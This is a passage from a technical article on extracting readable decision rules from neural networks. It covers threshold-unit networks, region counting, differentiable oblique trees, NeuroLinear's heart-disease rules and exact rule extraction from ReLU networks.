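For the pattern 001, the inequality for h₁ becomes x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 − t and the one for h₃ x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 + t. Together they require 2 + t ≤ 1 − t, so t is at most −0.5 and the pattern is impossible. For 110, the program gives t = 0.5, for example at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5. Known limits on the inputs can go into the program as inequalities. If both inputs ranged only from 0 to 1, h₃ would never output 1, so every pattern with h₃ = 1 would be impossible.

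Testing every pattern soon becomes impractical, but the planes usually cut the input space into far fewer regions than there are patterns. As *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness* (2020) notes, every region has its own pattern, but some patterns match no region. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) restates Thomas Zaslavsky's 1975 bound on the number of regions R into which h hyperplanes can cut a space of d dimensions:

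R ≤ C(h, 0) + C(h, 1) + … + C(h, d),

where C(h, j) is the number of ways to choose j planes out of h. Ten lines in the plane make at most 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions, against 1,024 patterns. The planes reach the bound only in general position, which for lines means that no two are parallel and no three meet in a point. Three lines in general position make seven regions. The example has six because two of its lines are parallel.

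The bound helps less when there are many inputs. In ten dimensions, ten planes can produce all 1,024 patterns. Twenty planes can make 616,666 regions, or 59% of the possible patterns, and thirty can make about 53 million, or 5%. The bound therefore rules out few patterns when there are few units per input, and it still leaves a great many regions when there are more.

*Dissecting Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to find the regions without listing the patterns. The method adds one hyperplane at a time and splits every region the hyperplane crosses. In the example, the line of h₁ cuts the square in two, and the line of h₂ cuts both parts, making four regions. The line of h₃ crosses only the two regions where h₁ outputs 1, so the total rises to six.

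Linear programming can decide whether a plane crosses a region. If the extractor stores one point from each region, the side of the new plane containing that point cannot be empty, so only the other side needs a test. With two inputs, where the planes are lines, ten lines take at most 175 tests and thirty take at most 4,525, although thirty lines have more than a billion possible patterns. *Dissecting Deep Neural Networks* states that the number of regions in practice is significantly below the theoretical maximum.

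An extractor can also use only the patterns found in the training data, as with the IMLP. Some of the remaining patterns are impossible, and others are possible but unseen. If the minimiser treats them all as impossible, the rules are shorter, but they may give a new case with an unseen pattern a different class from the network's. Linear programming identifies the impossible patterns, and the minimiser can assign these to whichever class shortens the rules. The network itself can classify the possible but unseen patterns.

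### Why threshold units are hard to train

As in the IMLP, a small change to a threshold unit's weights usually doesn't change its output on any training case. *Almost Uniform Sampling From Neural Networks* (2019) points out that, in a space with one axis for each of the unit's weights, every training case defines a hyperplane, the set of weights for which the unit's sum on that case is zero. These hyperplanes divide the space into chambers. Within a chamber, the unit's output on each training case stays the same, so the gradient of the training error is zero, and the error can change only when the weights cross into another chamber.

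Training a threshold unit is therefore a choice among a finite number of ways to divide the cases. *Globally Optimal Training of Neural Networks with Threshold Activation Functions* (2023) gives an example with three training cases, whose single input is −1, 0 or 1. One unit can't output 1 for just the middle case or just the two outer cases, so it can produce only six of the eight possible divisions. A second layer of threshold units can produce all eight.

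In principle, a program could search the chambers for the best network. *Almost Uniform Sampling From Neural Networks* derives a randomised training algorithm that reaches the lowest possible error for any feedforward threshold network. Its running time grows with nᵂ, where n is the number of training cases and W is the number of weights and biases, so it is polynomial only if W is fixed. A network with ten inputs, three threshold units and one output unit has 37 weights and biases. With 200 cases, 200³⁷ is about 10⁸⁵, so the guarantee has no practical use here.

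Simulated annealing, which Bologna used for the IMLP, would also work for an OMLP, but an OMLP unit on ten inputs has eleven weights to adjust, whereas an IMLP unit has two. OC1, the oblique tree program of Murthy and colleagues, also uses random changes. *Using Oblique Decision Trees for the Morphological Classification of Galaxies* explains that OC1 chooses each test before the next, without checking whether a poor test now would allow a better tree later.

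To train the network by backpropagation, one can use sigmoids, which are smooth, and replace each with a threshold after training. The replacement can change the class assigned to a case. In the three-unit example with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, two threshold units output 1, so the output sum is 1 and the network assigns the case to the first class. Sigmoids with the same weights output about 0.52, 0.52 and 0.29, so the output sum is −0.32 and the network assigns the case to the second class.

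Making the sigmoids twenty times steeper raises the sum to 0.52 and restores the right class, but it also weakens the training signal. Where a unit's weighted sum is 0.5, an ordinary sigmoid has a slope of 0.235, while the steep one has a slope below 0.001. A common compromise is to start with gentle sigmoids and steepen them gradually during training.

Another option is the straight-through estimator, which uses the thresholds to compute the network's output and the slope of a smoother function to compute the gradient. The DIMLP's training is similar, but its two functions nearly coincide, whereas a single threshold differs from the sigmoid by up to 0.5.

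### An exact network for oblique trees

Bologna's summary of the thesis gives test results for the IMLP but none for the OMLP, so evidence on trained oblique conditions has to come from later models. The most relevant is DTSemNet, a network exactly equivalent to an oblique decision tree, which Subrat Prasad Panda and colleagues introduced in 2024. Panda, Genest and Easwaran extended it and tested it more widely in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026).

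DTSemNet uses rectified linear units (ReLUs) instead of threshold units. A ReLU outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses the shape of the tree, then builds the network from it in four steps.

1. For every test i in the tree, a linear unit computes the weighted sum aᵢ(x). The test is true if this sum is positive.
2. Two ReLUs receive aᵢ(x) and −aᵢ(x). One of them outputs the absolute value |aᵢ(x)| and the other outputs 0, depending on the result of the test.
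3. Every leaf, or end point of the tree, gets a score, which is a sum of ReLU outputs. For a test on the path to the leaf, the score includes only the ReLU for the result that leads there. For any other test, it includes both.
4. The score of a class is the highest score among its leaves, and the network chooses the class with the highest score.

The score of a leaf is thus the total of all |aᵢ(x)| minus the values of the tests on its path that x fails. The leaf that the tree selects has no failed tests, so it scores the full total and every other leaf scores less. This proves that the network and the tree agree on every input that does not lie exactly on a plane.

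The three-unit example can be written as a tree that first tests x₁ + x₂ > 2, then x₁ + x₂ > 1, and finally x₁ > x₂. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.7, the three weighted sums are −0.3, 0.7 and 0.3, and their absolute values add up to 1.3.

| Leaf | Class | Failed test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ > 2 | first | x₁ + x₂ > 2 | 1.0 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | second | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 < x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 and x₁ > x₂ | first | none | 1.3 |
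| 1 < x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | second | x₁ ≤ x₂ | 1.0 |

The first class scores 1.3 and the second scores 1.0, so the network predicts the first. If the true class were the second, training would have to close the gap of 0.3, which is the value of x₁ − x₂. The gap changes smoothly with the weights of that test, so the gradient shows how to move the plane to put the case on the other side. Training changes only the weights of the tests. The connections that encode the shape of the tree stay at 0 or 1, and after training the tests can be copied straight back into the tree.

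Such a tree is also easier to turn into rules than an OMLP. A tree with m tests has m + 1 leaves, and each leaf is one rule, so there is no table of 2ᵐ patterns to minimise. However, the designer has to fix the depth in advance, and Panda and colleagues leave automatic growing and pruning to future work. The tree is "exact" only in the sense that it gives the same classes as the trained function. Gradient descent may still settle on a poor set of weights.

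Panda and colleagues compared DTSemNet with three other methods, among others. DGT (Dense Gradient Trees) trains oblique trees with straight-through estimators, TAO improves an existing tree by readjusting its tests level by level, and CART is the classical program for axis-parallel trees. On 14 small datasets with trees of at most four levels, and on eight larger ones with deeper trees, DTSemNet had the best average accuracy every time, alone or tied. Some of the results, in per cent:

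| Dataset | Inputs | Maximum depth | DTSemNet | DGT | TAO | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance Scale | 4 | 4 | 90.2 | 88.6 | 77.4 | 74.9 |
| Breast Cancer | 9 | 4 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 94.7 | 94.7 |
| Optical Recognition | 64 | 4 | 93.3 | 91.9 | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 780 | 8 | 96.2 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 85.6 |
| Letter | 16 | 10 | 89.2 | 86.1 | 87.4 | 70.1 |

The maximum depth does not apply to CART on the last two datasets. The TAO and CART figures come from earlier publications, so small differences from them mean little. The comparison with DGT is more informative because its design is so similar to DTSemNet's. DTSemNet is about one percentage point more accurate on average, which suggests that straight-through estimators reduce accuracy somewhat but still produce good trees. Training times are also similar, at 306 seconds for DTSemNet and 288 for DGT on MNIST.

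The advantage over axis-parallel trees is much larger, but the limit on depth exaggerates it. A tree of depth four has at most 15 tests. For Optical Recognition, that means up to 15 thresholds in an axis-parallel tree and up to 975 constants in an oblique one. Balance Scale gives a fairer comparison. DTSemNet did best there with trees of depth two, which have at most three tests and 15 constants. These beat CART's deeper trees, which have up to 15 thresholds, by 15 points. A full tree of depth eight on MNIST has 255 tests with 781 constants each, or almost 200,000 numbers, so it can be written out as rules but nobody could read them.

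When a tree predicts a number instead of a class, the gradient is flat again. Each leaf has its own linear formula, and only the selected leaf's formula produces the output. A slight change in the tests doesn't change which leaf is selected, so the output stays the same. The 2024 version handled this with one straight-through estimator at the output. The 2026 version blends the formulas of the four highest-scoring leaves, giving more weight to higher scores, and gradually reduces the number of leaves in the blend to one. Once one leaf remains, the program freezes the tests and adjusts only the formulas.

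This annealing gave the lowest error, alone or tied, on 13 of 15 datasets. The gain was largest on CTSlice, which has 384 inputs, where the root-mean-square error fell from 1.45 to 1.09. The straight-through version had sent most of that dataset to only eight leaves, while the annealed version made substantial use of twenty. In a separate experiment, Panda and colleagues froze a known tree except for the two weights of its first test. The straight-through estimator got stuck at a poor solution, while blending two leaves moved the weights steadily towards the right values. The description "approximation-free" is slightly overstated, because training blends the outputs of several leaves and the final tree uses only one.

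In *Hinge Regression Tree*, Li, Lin and Xu (2026) also predict numbers but fit one test at a time. Finding the best oblique test is NP-hard, so they instead fit two linear formulas to the cases at a node and predict the larger of the two values, or the smaller. The plane on which the formulas are equal becomes the test. If the target is |x₁ − x₂|, for example, the larger of x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ fits it perfectly, and the test is x₁ > x₂. The program assigns each case to the formula that currently applies to it, refits both by least squares, moves part or all of the way to the new solution, and repeats. Li and colleagues prove that with a suitable step size the error at the node falls steadily and converges, although this doesn't guarantee the best test.

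### Limiting the inputs in a condition

These training methods almost never set a weight to exactly zero, so they don't make conditions short. The designer can instead limit each condition to M inputs. The IMLP corresponds to M = 1 and the OMLP to M = d, the total number of inputs. The simplest way to enforce an intermediate M in a network is to remove connections before training so that each first-layer unit receives only M inputs.

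With M = 2, every condition remains easy to plot. Upadhya and Cohen name three methods that restrict oblique trees in this way, BiCART, BiTAO and BiDT, and consider them promising for building accurate, compact trees. Sixty inputs form 1,770 pairs, so a program can try them all. But if the class depends on a sum of three inputs, conditions on two inputs can only approximate the boundary, much as boxes approximate a tilted line.

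Some problems also give a learner no sign of progress until it uses enough inputs at once. The XOR problem is again an example. Two inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the first class consists of the cases in which exactly one of them exceeds 0.5. Any axis-parallel cut leaves both classes equally common on either side, so a program that looks for the best single cut has no reason to prefer one over another. The oblique cut x₁ + x₂ < 0.5 isolates a corner that belongs entirely to the second class. With three inputs, and the first class defined by an odd number of them exceeding 0.5, any condition on only two inputs leaves the classes equally common, so the learner needs all three.

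*Optimizing High-Dimensional Oblique Splits* (Chi, 2025) shows how quickly running time can grow when conditions need to combine more inputs. Let p be the number of inputs and s₀ the number that a condition must combine for the learner to make steady progress. To reach the error rate guaranteed by the paper's theory, the method's running time must grow at least in proportion to C(p, s₀), the number of ways to choose s₀ inputs out of p. For 100 inputs, this is 100 when s₀ = 1, 4,950 when s₀ = 2, 161,700 when s₀ = 3 and about 75 million when s₀ = 5. Allowing more inputs per condition than the problem requires doesn't raise this minimum, but s₀ is usually unknown. The result applies to trees built from randomly sampled conditions. It doesn't show that gradient descent must take as long, though gradient descent has no comparable guarantee of success.

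Chi's own method, the progressive tree, spreads the search over many rounds. In each round, the program draws 100 random sets of weights with at most s nonzero entries and builds a new tree from these and the conditions kept from the previous round. It then keeps only the conditions that the new tree uses. The user can stop after any round and still have a single tree. Chi also adds the kept conditions to random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees. This improves accuracy but no longer produces a short list of rules.

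For gradient training, the usual alternative to a fixed limit is a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty moves every weight towards zero by the same amount at each step, and the program sets a weight to zero when it would otherwise change sign. If that amount is 0.001, a weight of 0.05 that doesn't help reduce the error reaches zero after 50 steps. As with spherical conditions, the inputs need a common scale first, because an input measured in small units gets a small weight and largely escapes the penalty.

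With pure threshold units, training can reduce the penalty without removing any inputs, because dividing all of a unit's weights and its bias by 1,000 also divides the penalty by 1,000 but leaves the unit's output unchanged. Chi avoids this by giving every weight vector a length of 1, so the squares of its weights add up to 1. With the same normalisation in an OMLP, the sum of the absolute weights is 1 for a condition on one input and about 3.16 for a condition on ten equally weighted inputs, so the penalty again favours short conditions.

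## Extracting oblique rules from an ordinary trained network

The threshold units of an OMLP give exact planes but are hard to train. The alternative is to train an ordinary network by backpropagation and derive the rules afterwards. El Mekkaoui and colleagues distinguish pedagogical methods, which use only the network's outputs, from decompositional methods, which derive rules for individual units and then combine them. Decompositional methods suit oblique rules because every unit in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs. But a smooth unit has no threshold, so the method has to find one.

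### NeuroLinear

In *NeuroLinear*, Setiono and Liu (1997) derive the thresholds from the training data. Their earlier method divided each continuous input into intervals before training, so its conditions were axis-parallel. NeuroLinear trains on the continuous inputs and divides the hidden units' outputs into intervals. Each output depends on a weighted sum of the inputs, so each interval boundary corresponds to a plane in the input space, usually a tilted one.

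The network has one hidden layer of tanh units. The tanh function is S-shaped like the sigmoid but runs from −1 to 1. Extracting the rules takes five steps.

1. Train the network with a penalty on its weights, then remove the connections with small weights while the training accuracy stays acceptable.
2. Divide the outputs of each remaining hidden unit into a few intervals.
3. Find rules that give the class for each combination of intervals.
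4. Apply the inverse of tanh to the ends of the intervals, which turns them into thresholds on weighted sums.
5. Substitute the resulting conditions into the rules from step 3.

With the settings that Setiono and Liu used in their experiments, the penalty for a weight w is

0.1 · 10w²/(1 + 10w²) + 0.001 · w².

The first term is 0.091 for a weight of 1 and 0.098 for a weight of 2. A large weight can therefore grow without adding much to the penalty, while a small one shrinks unless it clearly reduces the error. Unlike a penalty on absolute weights, this one leaves useless weights close to zero instead of exactly zero, so the program still has to prune them.

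For the second step, Setiono and Liu use an algorithm called Chi2. It starts with a separate interval for every distinct output and merges neighbouring intervals that have a similar mix of classes. The measure of similarity is the chi-squared statistic

χ² = Σ (A − E)²/E,

where A is the number of cases of one class in one of the two intervals, and E is the number expected if both had the same mix. Suppose that one interval contains 8 positive and 2 negative cases and its neighbour contains 7 and 3. The expected numbers are 7.5 and 2.5 in each, and χ² is 0.27. For neighbours with 9 and 1 against 2 and 8, χ² is 9.9. Chi2 merges the most similar neighbours first and gradually raises the limit for merging. It stops when another merger would give the same combination of intervals to cases of different classes. These classes are presumably the network's own answers, because the cases that the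 network misclassifies would otherwise block most mergers.

### The heart disease rules

Setiono and Liu demonstrated the method on the Cleveland heart disease data, using the 297 patients with complete records. They trained a network with four hidden units on 90% of the patients. Pruning left two hidden units and ten connections. The accuracy was 86.14% on the training set and 80.00% on the test set (24 of 30 patients).

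One of the two remaining units receives only the patient's sex, with a weight of 1.03. The other, called the clinical unit here, receives seven inputs. The last two connections lead from these units to the output. Setiono and Liu identify the attributes by code numbers, and the names below come from the dataset's standard documentation.

| Input to the clinical unit | Weight in the network | Coefficient in the final rules |
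|---|---|---|
| Non-anginal chest pain (0 or 1) | 0.90 | 71.02 |
| Typical angina (0 or 1) | 1.76 | 138.20 |
| Angina during exercise (0 or 1) | −0.61 | −47.83 |
| Upward slope of the ST segment (0 or 1) | 0.84 | 65.93 |
| No major vessel coloured in fluoroscopy (0 or 1) | 1.28 | 100.36 |
| Resting blood pressure, B | −1.35 | −1 |
| ST depression, D | −1.73 | −21.87 |

The ST segment is part of the electrocardiogram, and its depression during exercise can indicate poor blood supply to the heart. The weights for B and D apply to values rescaled to the range 0 to 1, while the final coefficients apply to the original values.

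Chi2 found two intervals for the sex unit, divided at 0.77, and three for the clinical unit, divided at 0.05 and 0.47. A rule generator called X2R then described the six possible combinations with two rules and a default:

- if the clinical unit's output is at least 0.47, then negative (no heart disease);
- if the clinical unit's output is at least 0.05 but below 0.47, and the sex unit's output is below 0.77, then negative;
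- otherwise, positive.

The inverse of tanh turns 0.77 into 1.02. The sex unit's sum is 1.03 for men and 0 for women, so the condition on this unit means that the patient is a woman. For the clinical unit, 0.47 becomes 0.51, and 0.05 stays at 0.05.

The rescaled blood pressure is (B − 94)/106, so its contribution to the sum is −1.35(B − 94)/106, or about 1.197 − 0.01274B. Moving the constant to the other side changes the threshold from 0.51 to −0.687. Dividing everything by 0.01274 then gives blood pressure a coefficient of −1 and the threshold a value of −53.95. The same steps turn 0.05 into −90.07. If S is the sum of the seven inputs multiplied by their final coefficients, the rules are:

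- if S ≥ −53.95, then negative;
- if the patient is a woman and −90.07 ≤ S < −53.95, then negative;
- otherwise, positive.

These rules are hard to use directly because S mixes yes-or-no findings with measurements. Fixing the yes-or-no findings leaves one condition on two continuous variables, B and D. The patient is negative if B + 21.87D is at most some threshold. Setiono and Liu work out four cases, setting any yes-or-no finding not mentioned to 0.

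| Patient | Negative if B + 21.87D is at most |
|---|---|
| Woman | 90.07 |
| Man | 53.95 |
| Man with non-anginal chest pain | 124.97 |
| Man with typical angina | 192.15 |

On a chart of blood pressure against ST depression, these are parallel lines. The threshold starts at 53.95 for men and 90.07 for women, and each finding present adds its coefficient from the first table. For example, a man with non-anginal chest pain and a blood pressure of 120 is negative at an ST depression of 0.2, where the sum is 124.4, and positive at 0.3, where it is 126.6.

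Setiono and Liu regard these shifting thresholds as an advantage over C4.5rules, the program that turns C4.5's trees into rules, because its output doesn't allow this kind of comparison between patients. But in two of their four cases the threshold has no practical effect, because blood pressure in the data ranges from 94 to 200 and B + 21.87D can't be as low as 90.07 or 53.95. Everyone in those two groups is positive. Setiono and Liu count 24 combinations of the yes-or-no inputs, but they leave out the finding on the vessels, which brings the total to 48. Within the range of the data, six of these always give a positive answer, three always give a negative one, and the line divides the patients in the other 39.

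Writing the rules this way also makes odd patterns visible. For example, typical angina raises the threshold by 138, which makes a negative diagnosis more likely. A physician would probably expect the opposite and could check whether the cause is the coding of the data, the selection of patients or the network.

The rules match the network's accuracy on both the training and test sets, but their boundary is slightly different. As Setiono and Liu describe the network, its output unit has no bias. For women, whose sex unit outputs 0, the network's answer therefore changes where the clinical unit's sum is exactly 0. Chi2 placed the cut at 0.05, which moves the rules' boundary by about 4 points of blood pressure. The network's boundary is flat in this example because only one hidden unit receives continuous inputs. With two or more such units, the network's boundary is generally curved, and NeuroLinear's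 planes only approximate it.

### Fewer rules with longer conditions

Setiono and Liu compared NeuroLinear with C4.5rules on five datasets. For NeuroLinear, they ran ten-fold cross-validation ten times, training 100 networks per dataset. They trained each network on nine tenths of the cases and tested it on the remaining tenth.

| Dataset | Network accuracy (%) | NeuroLinear accuracy (%) | C4.5rules accuracy (%) | NeuroLinear rules | C4.5rules rules |
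|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 83.84 | 83.64 | 84.22 | 6.60 | 14.60 |
| Boston housing | 81.52 | 80.60 | 83.81 | 3.05 | 15.20 |
| Cleveland heart disease | 78.92 | 78.15 | 75.45 | 5.69 | 12.90 |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 94.57 | 95.73 | 95.28 | 2.89 | 8.90 |
| Sonar | 88.63 | 85.39 | 85.61 | 7.03 | 9.70 |

None of the differences in accuracy between NeuroLinear and C4.5rules is statistically significant, but the results varied so much between test sets that the comparison could easily have missed a real difference of two or three points. The difference in the number of rules is significant on every dataset. Setiono and Liu describe the fidelity of the rules as high but give no figure for it. On the sonar data, the rules are about three points less accurate than the networks, so the two must disagree on some cases.

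The number of rules also depends heavily on the network. On the heart disease data, the mean is 5.69 rules and the standard deviation is 4.25, so the example with two rules and a default is simpler than a typical result.

The rule count also doesn't reflect the length of the conditions. The main heart disease rule, S ≥ −53.95, has a single condition with seven inputs. That condition has seven coefficients and a threshold, but one coefficient is fixed at −1, which leaves seven free constants. The rule for women uses the same weighted sum with one more threshold, so the whole set has eight free constants and a test of the patient's sex.

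In a set from C4.5rules, each condition on a continuous input has one threshold. If the rules averaged two conditions each, 12.90 rules would contain about 26 conditions, but Setiono and Liu don't report the actual number. NeuroLinear's rules may share weighted sums, and there are at most as many different sums as hidden units, so no more than four in these experiments. However, a single sum on the sonar data can have up to 60 coefficients if pruning removes none. NeuroLinear produces fewer rules, but the table alone can't show that they are easier to understand.

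### Trees and polyhedra from hidden units

In *A connectionist approach to generating oblique decision trees* (1999), Setiono and Liu replaced the intervals with a decision tree. They again trained and pruned the network, but then used its hidden outputs as the tree's inputs. Each test in the tree compares one hidden output with a threshold, and inverting the activation function turns that comparison into an oblique test on the original inputs. In the heart disease example, the tree could first test whether the clinical unit's output is at least 0.47, then whether it is at least 0.05, and finally test the patient's sex.

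This makes the search for oblique tests much easier than in a program such as OC1, because training the network has already set the directions of the planes and the tree program only has to place the thresholds. With 267 training patients and four hidden units, the program compares at most about 1,070 tests. The 1999 paper reports that its trees were more accurate and smaller than both axis-parallel trees and other oblique trees on a wide range of problems. Trees with long tests are easier to make small, for the same reason as with NeuroLinear.

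Both methods choose thresholds that fit the training cases. Maire (1999), in *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra*, instead treats extraction as an inversion problem, finding all the inputs that the network assigns to a given class. His method starts with a region of outputs and works back through the layers, representing the region at each stage as a union of polyhedra. It can make the fidelity of the resulting rules arbitrarily high.

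A network with two sigmoid units shows why. Suppose that it chooses the first class when 2h₁ + 2h₂ > 3, where h₁ and h₂ are the hidden outputs. On a chart of h₁ against h₂, this region is a triangle in the top right corner of the unit square. The box "h₁ > 0.75 and h₂ > 0.75" lies entirely inside the triangle. Applying the inverse of the sigmoid to both thresholds gives the rule

if a₁ > 1.10 and a₂ > 1.10, then first class,

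where a₁ and a₂ are the units' weighted sums. This is an oblique rule that holds for every possible input, including those outside the training data. But the box fills only half of the triangle. Adding the boxes "h₁ > 0.9 and h₂ > 0.6" and "h₁ > 0.6 and h₂ > 0.9" raises the share to 74%, and more boxes can bring it as close to 100% as desired. The cost is again a larger number of rules.

Another approach replaces the activation function with straight lines. *Opening the Neural Network Blackbox* (Setiono, Leow and Thong, 2000) does this for networks that predict a number. Its method, REFANN, approximates each tanh unit with three linear pieces, so H hidden units divide the inputs into at most 3ᴴ regions, each with a linear formula for the prediction.

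On car fuel consumption data, pruning left one hidden unit with seven inputs, and the approximation gave two regions separated by an oblique boundary. The root-mean-square error rose only from 2.91 to 3.00 miles per gallon. On computer performance data, the error rose from 15.82 to 21.52, so an approximation with three pieces can have too few.

Setiono and colleagues consider oblique conditions difficult for users, so they offer an optional last step in which C4.5 describes the regions with axis-parallel rules. For the fuel data, C4.5 needed eight rules with 15 conditions and a default. Only one of the 40 test cars fell in a different region, and the error hardly changed. The oblique boundary is a shorter description, with seven free constants, but a reader may still prefer a rule such as "if horsepower is at most 98".

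### Exact rules from ReLU networks

Most of these approximations are unnecessary if the hidden units are ReLUs, because a ReLU already consists of two linear pieces, one for when it is off (output 0) and one for when it is on. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear function of its inputs. An extractor can therefore obtain exact rules by taking each pattern, writing down the conditions under which it occurs, and adding the condition that the linear function is positive.

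Take a network with two ReLUs that chooses the first class when

f = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − relu(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5

is positive. It has four patterns:

| x₁ + x₂ > 1 | x₁ > x₂ | f in this region | First class if |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −0.5 | never |
| no | yes | x₂ − x₁ − 0.5 | never |
| yes | no | x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 | x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 |
| yes | yes | 2x₂ − 1.5 | x₂ > 0.75 |

In the second row, f is always negative because x₂ is smaller than x₁. In the third row, a sum above 1.5 is also above 1, so the condition x₁ + x₂ > 1 is redundant. It is redundant in the last row too, because x₁ > x₂ > 0.75 already implies a sum above 1.5. The rules for the first class are:

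- if x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, then first class;
- if x₁ > x₂ and x₂ > 0.75, then first class.

Every other input belongs to the second class. Two of these boundaries, x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0.75, don't appear in the weights of either unit. The second is parallel to an axis, although both units have tilted planes. In an OMLP, the class can change only on a plane where some unit switches, but the output of a ReLU network also varies between these planes, so the class can change in the middle of a region.

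Deeper networks work in the same way, but the planes of their later units bend. If f were the sum entering a ReLU in a second hidden layer, that unit would switch along x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 on one side of the diagonal and along x₂ = 0.75 on the other. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, compute the right weights for each region by multiplying matrices. If Wᵢ contains the weights that lead out of layer i, and Aᵢ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off, the effective weights Dᵢ on the original inputs are

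D₀ = W₀ and Dᵢ = WᵢAᵢDᵢ₋₁.

Biases fit into the same formula as the weights of an extra input that is always 1.

The regions can also be arranged as a tree that tests one unit after another. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) gives an algorithm that turns a ReLU network with n neurons into an equivalent oblique tree of depth n, where each path from root to leaf is an on-off pattern. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, show that M neurons are enough to represent an oblique tree with 2ᴹ leaves, so 20 neurons can represent a tree with more than a million. They use this to train large trees with few parameters, but the rules in a tree that size would be hard to read.

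### Limiting the number of regions

Even a small trained network can have far too many regions to read. In *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) counted the regions of networks with two inputs and five hidden layers of 25 neurons. The 125 neurons have 2¹²⁵ conceivable on/off patterns, or about 4 × 10³⁷. A stricter bound that accounts for the number of inputs is still 3.7 × 10¹² regions. The five networks trained without a weight penalty had 6,717 regions on average. Five others trained with a penalty on absolute weights averaged 8,560, so small weights don't necessarily mean few regions.

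Monke and colleagues avoid most of the regions by building only the branches that at least one training case reaches. Their algorithm, RENTT, can add a branch later if a new case has an unseen pattern. The tree agrees with the network up to rounding error and has no more leaves than there are training cases.

RENTT was compared with ECDT, an exact method from 2020, on three small classification datasets. Doubling the number of hidden neurons multiplied RENTT's running time by less than 3 and ECDT's by about half a million, according to fitted curves. By extrapolation, RENTT would need 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory for 10,000 neurons.

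This makes the tree practical to compute but not easy to read. Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, point out that a trained network may have a nearly unique pattern for each case. The tree then has almost as many rules as cases, and each rule has a long list of oblique conditions. Monke and colleagues also acknowledge that their trees may be too complex to understand, and use them mainly to calculate how much each input contributes to a prediction. In the two-ReLU example with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.8, both units are on and f = 2x₂ − 1.5, so x₂ contributes 1.6 and x₁ contributes nothing. This explanation is exact, but it applies only to the region where both units are on.

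Building only the visited branches also leaves open whether the rules hold for other inputs. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proves that deciding whether a set of oblique rules holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Linear programming can quickly search for a counterexample within a single on-off pattern, but there may be too many patterns to check.

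A more direct approach is to change the network so that it has fewer regions. Plate and colleagues do this after training, in three stages. First, they find neurons that are on for at most 10% of a large sample of inputs, shift their biases until these neurons are always off in the sample, and remove them. Next, they merge pairs of neurons whose outputs are almost proportional. Finally, they shift the biases of neurons that are on for at least 90% of the sample so that these neurons are always on, which makes them linear. After each change, they adjust the biases of the next layer to compensate for the average error.

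On the networks trained without a penalty, this reduced the number of regions by 16%, from 6,717 to 5,670, and raised the mean absolute error from 0.023 to 0.101. Plate and colleagues also trained new networks with 20% fewer neurons to imitate the original ones (knowledge distillation). These had only 4,321 regions and an error of 0.035. Distillation took 765 seconds instead of 3, a serious disadvantage for Plate and colleagues, who want to speed up optimisation problems that contain a network. For someone extracting rules, the extra 13 minutes or so matter little, so distillation looks like the better choice, although 4,321 regions for two inputs are still far too many to read.

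Merging regions can reduce their number much further. Plate and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Gamba and colleagues, which found that many neighbouring regions of trained networks have almost the same linear function. *ORCAID* (2026), which produces oblique rules for systems that control a continuous action, merges similar regions in its own model. It fits a single linear formula to each pair of adjacent regions, compares that formula's error with the error of the two separate formulas, and repeats this until no further merger is possible. It also counts every non-zero coefficient towards the size of the model, so conditions with more terms add more to the total.

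Cheng and colleagues go further and give up exact regions in their method, REALM. It first distils the deep network into one with a single wide hidden layer, which has fewer regions. It then groups similar on-off patterns into a few clusters, called regimes, and fits a linear model to each, penalising the absolute values of its weights. The final prediction is a weighted average of these models' predictions, though usually only a few of them have much influence.

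To explain why a case belongs to a regime, Cheng and colleagues train a logistic regression that predicts the regime from the inputs. It scores each regime with a weighted sum of the inputs and picks the one with the highest score. The boundary between any two regimes is therefore a plane, and with K regimes, K − 1 oblique conditions describe each one. In the standard version, the logistic regression only approximates the actual assignment, so the explanation can be wrong about individual cases. In another version, the logistic regression assigns the regimes itself, and Cheng and colleagues report comparable performance. This version is better for rule extraction because the conditions describe how the model actually assigns cases. Their theoretical analysis also suggests limiting the number of regimes, because adding more can improve the approximation but makes small input changes more likely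 to move a case into a different regime.

Exact rules are readable only when they come from a very small network. Two ReLUs in one hidden layer divide the input space into at most four regions, and four ReLUs into at most 16, regardless of the number of inputs. NeuroLinear's penalty and pruning can reduce a network to this size when the problem allows it, as they did with the heart disease data. Using ReLUs instead of tanh units would then make the Chi2 step unnecessary.

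## Building and reading quadric rules

Describing a disc takes many oblique conditions but only one quadric condition. Bologna created the HOOMLP for regions of this kind. Its boundaries are paraboloids, ellipsoids and spheres in any number of dimensions. The abstract of his thesis reports no tests of this model.

The design that follows is a reconstruction from this short description, and Bologna's own may differ. It takes an OMLP and feeds the squares and products of the inputs to every first-layer threshold unit, alongside the inputs themselves. With two inputs, a unit computes

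w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₁² + w₄x₂² + w₅x₁x₂

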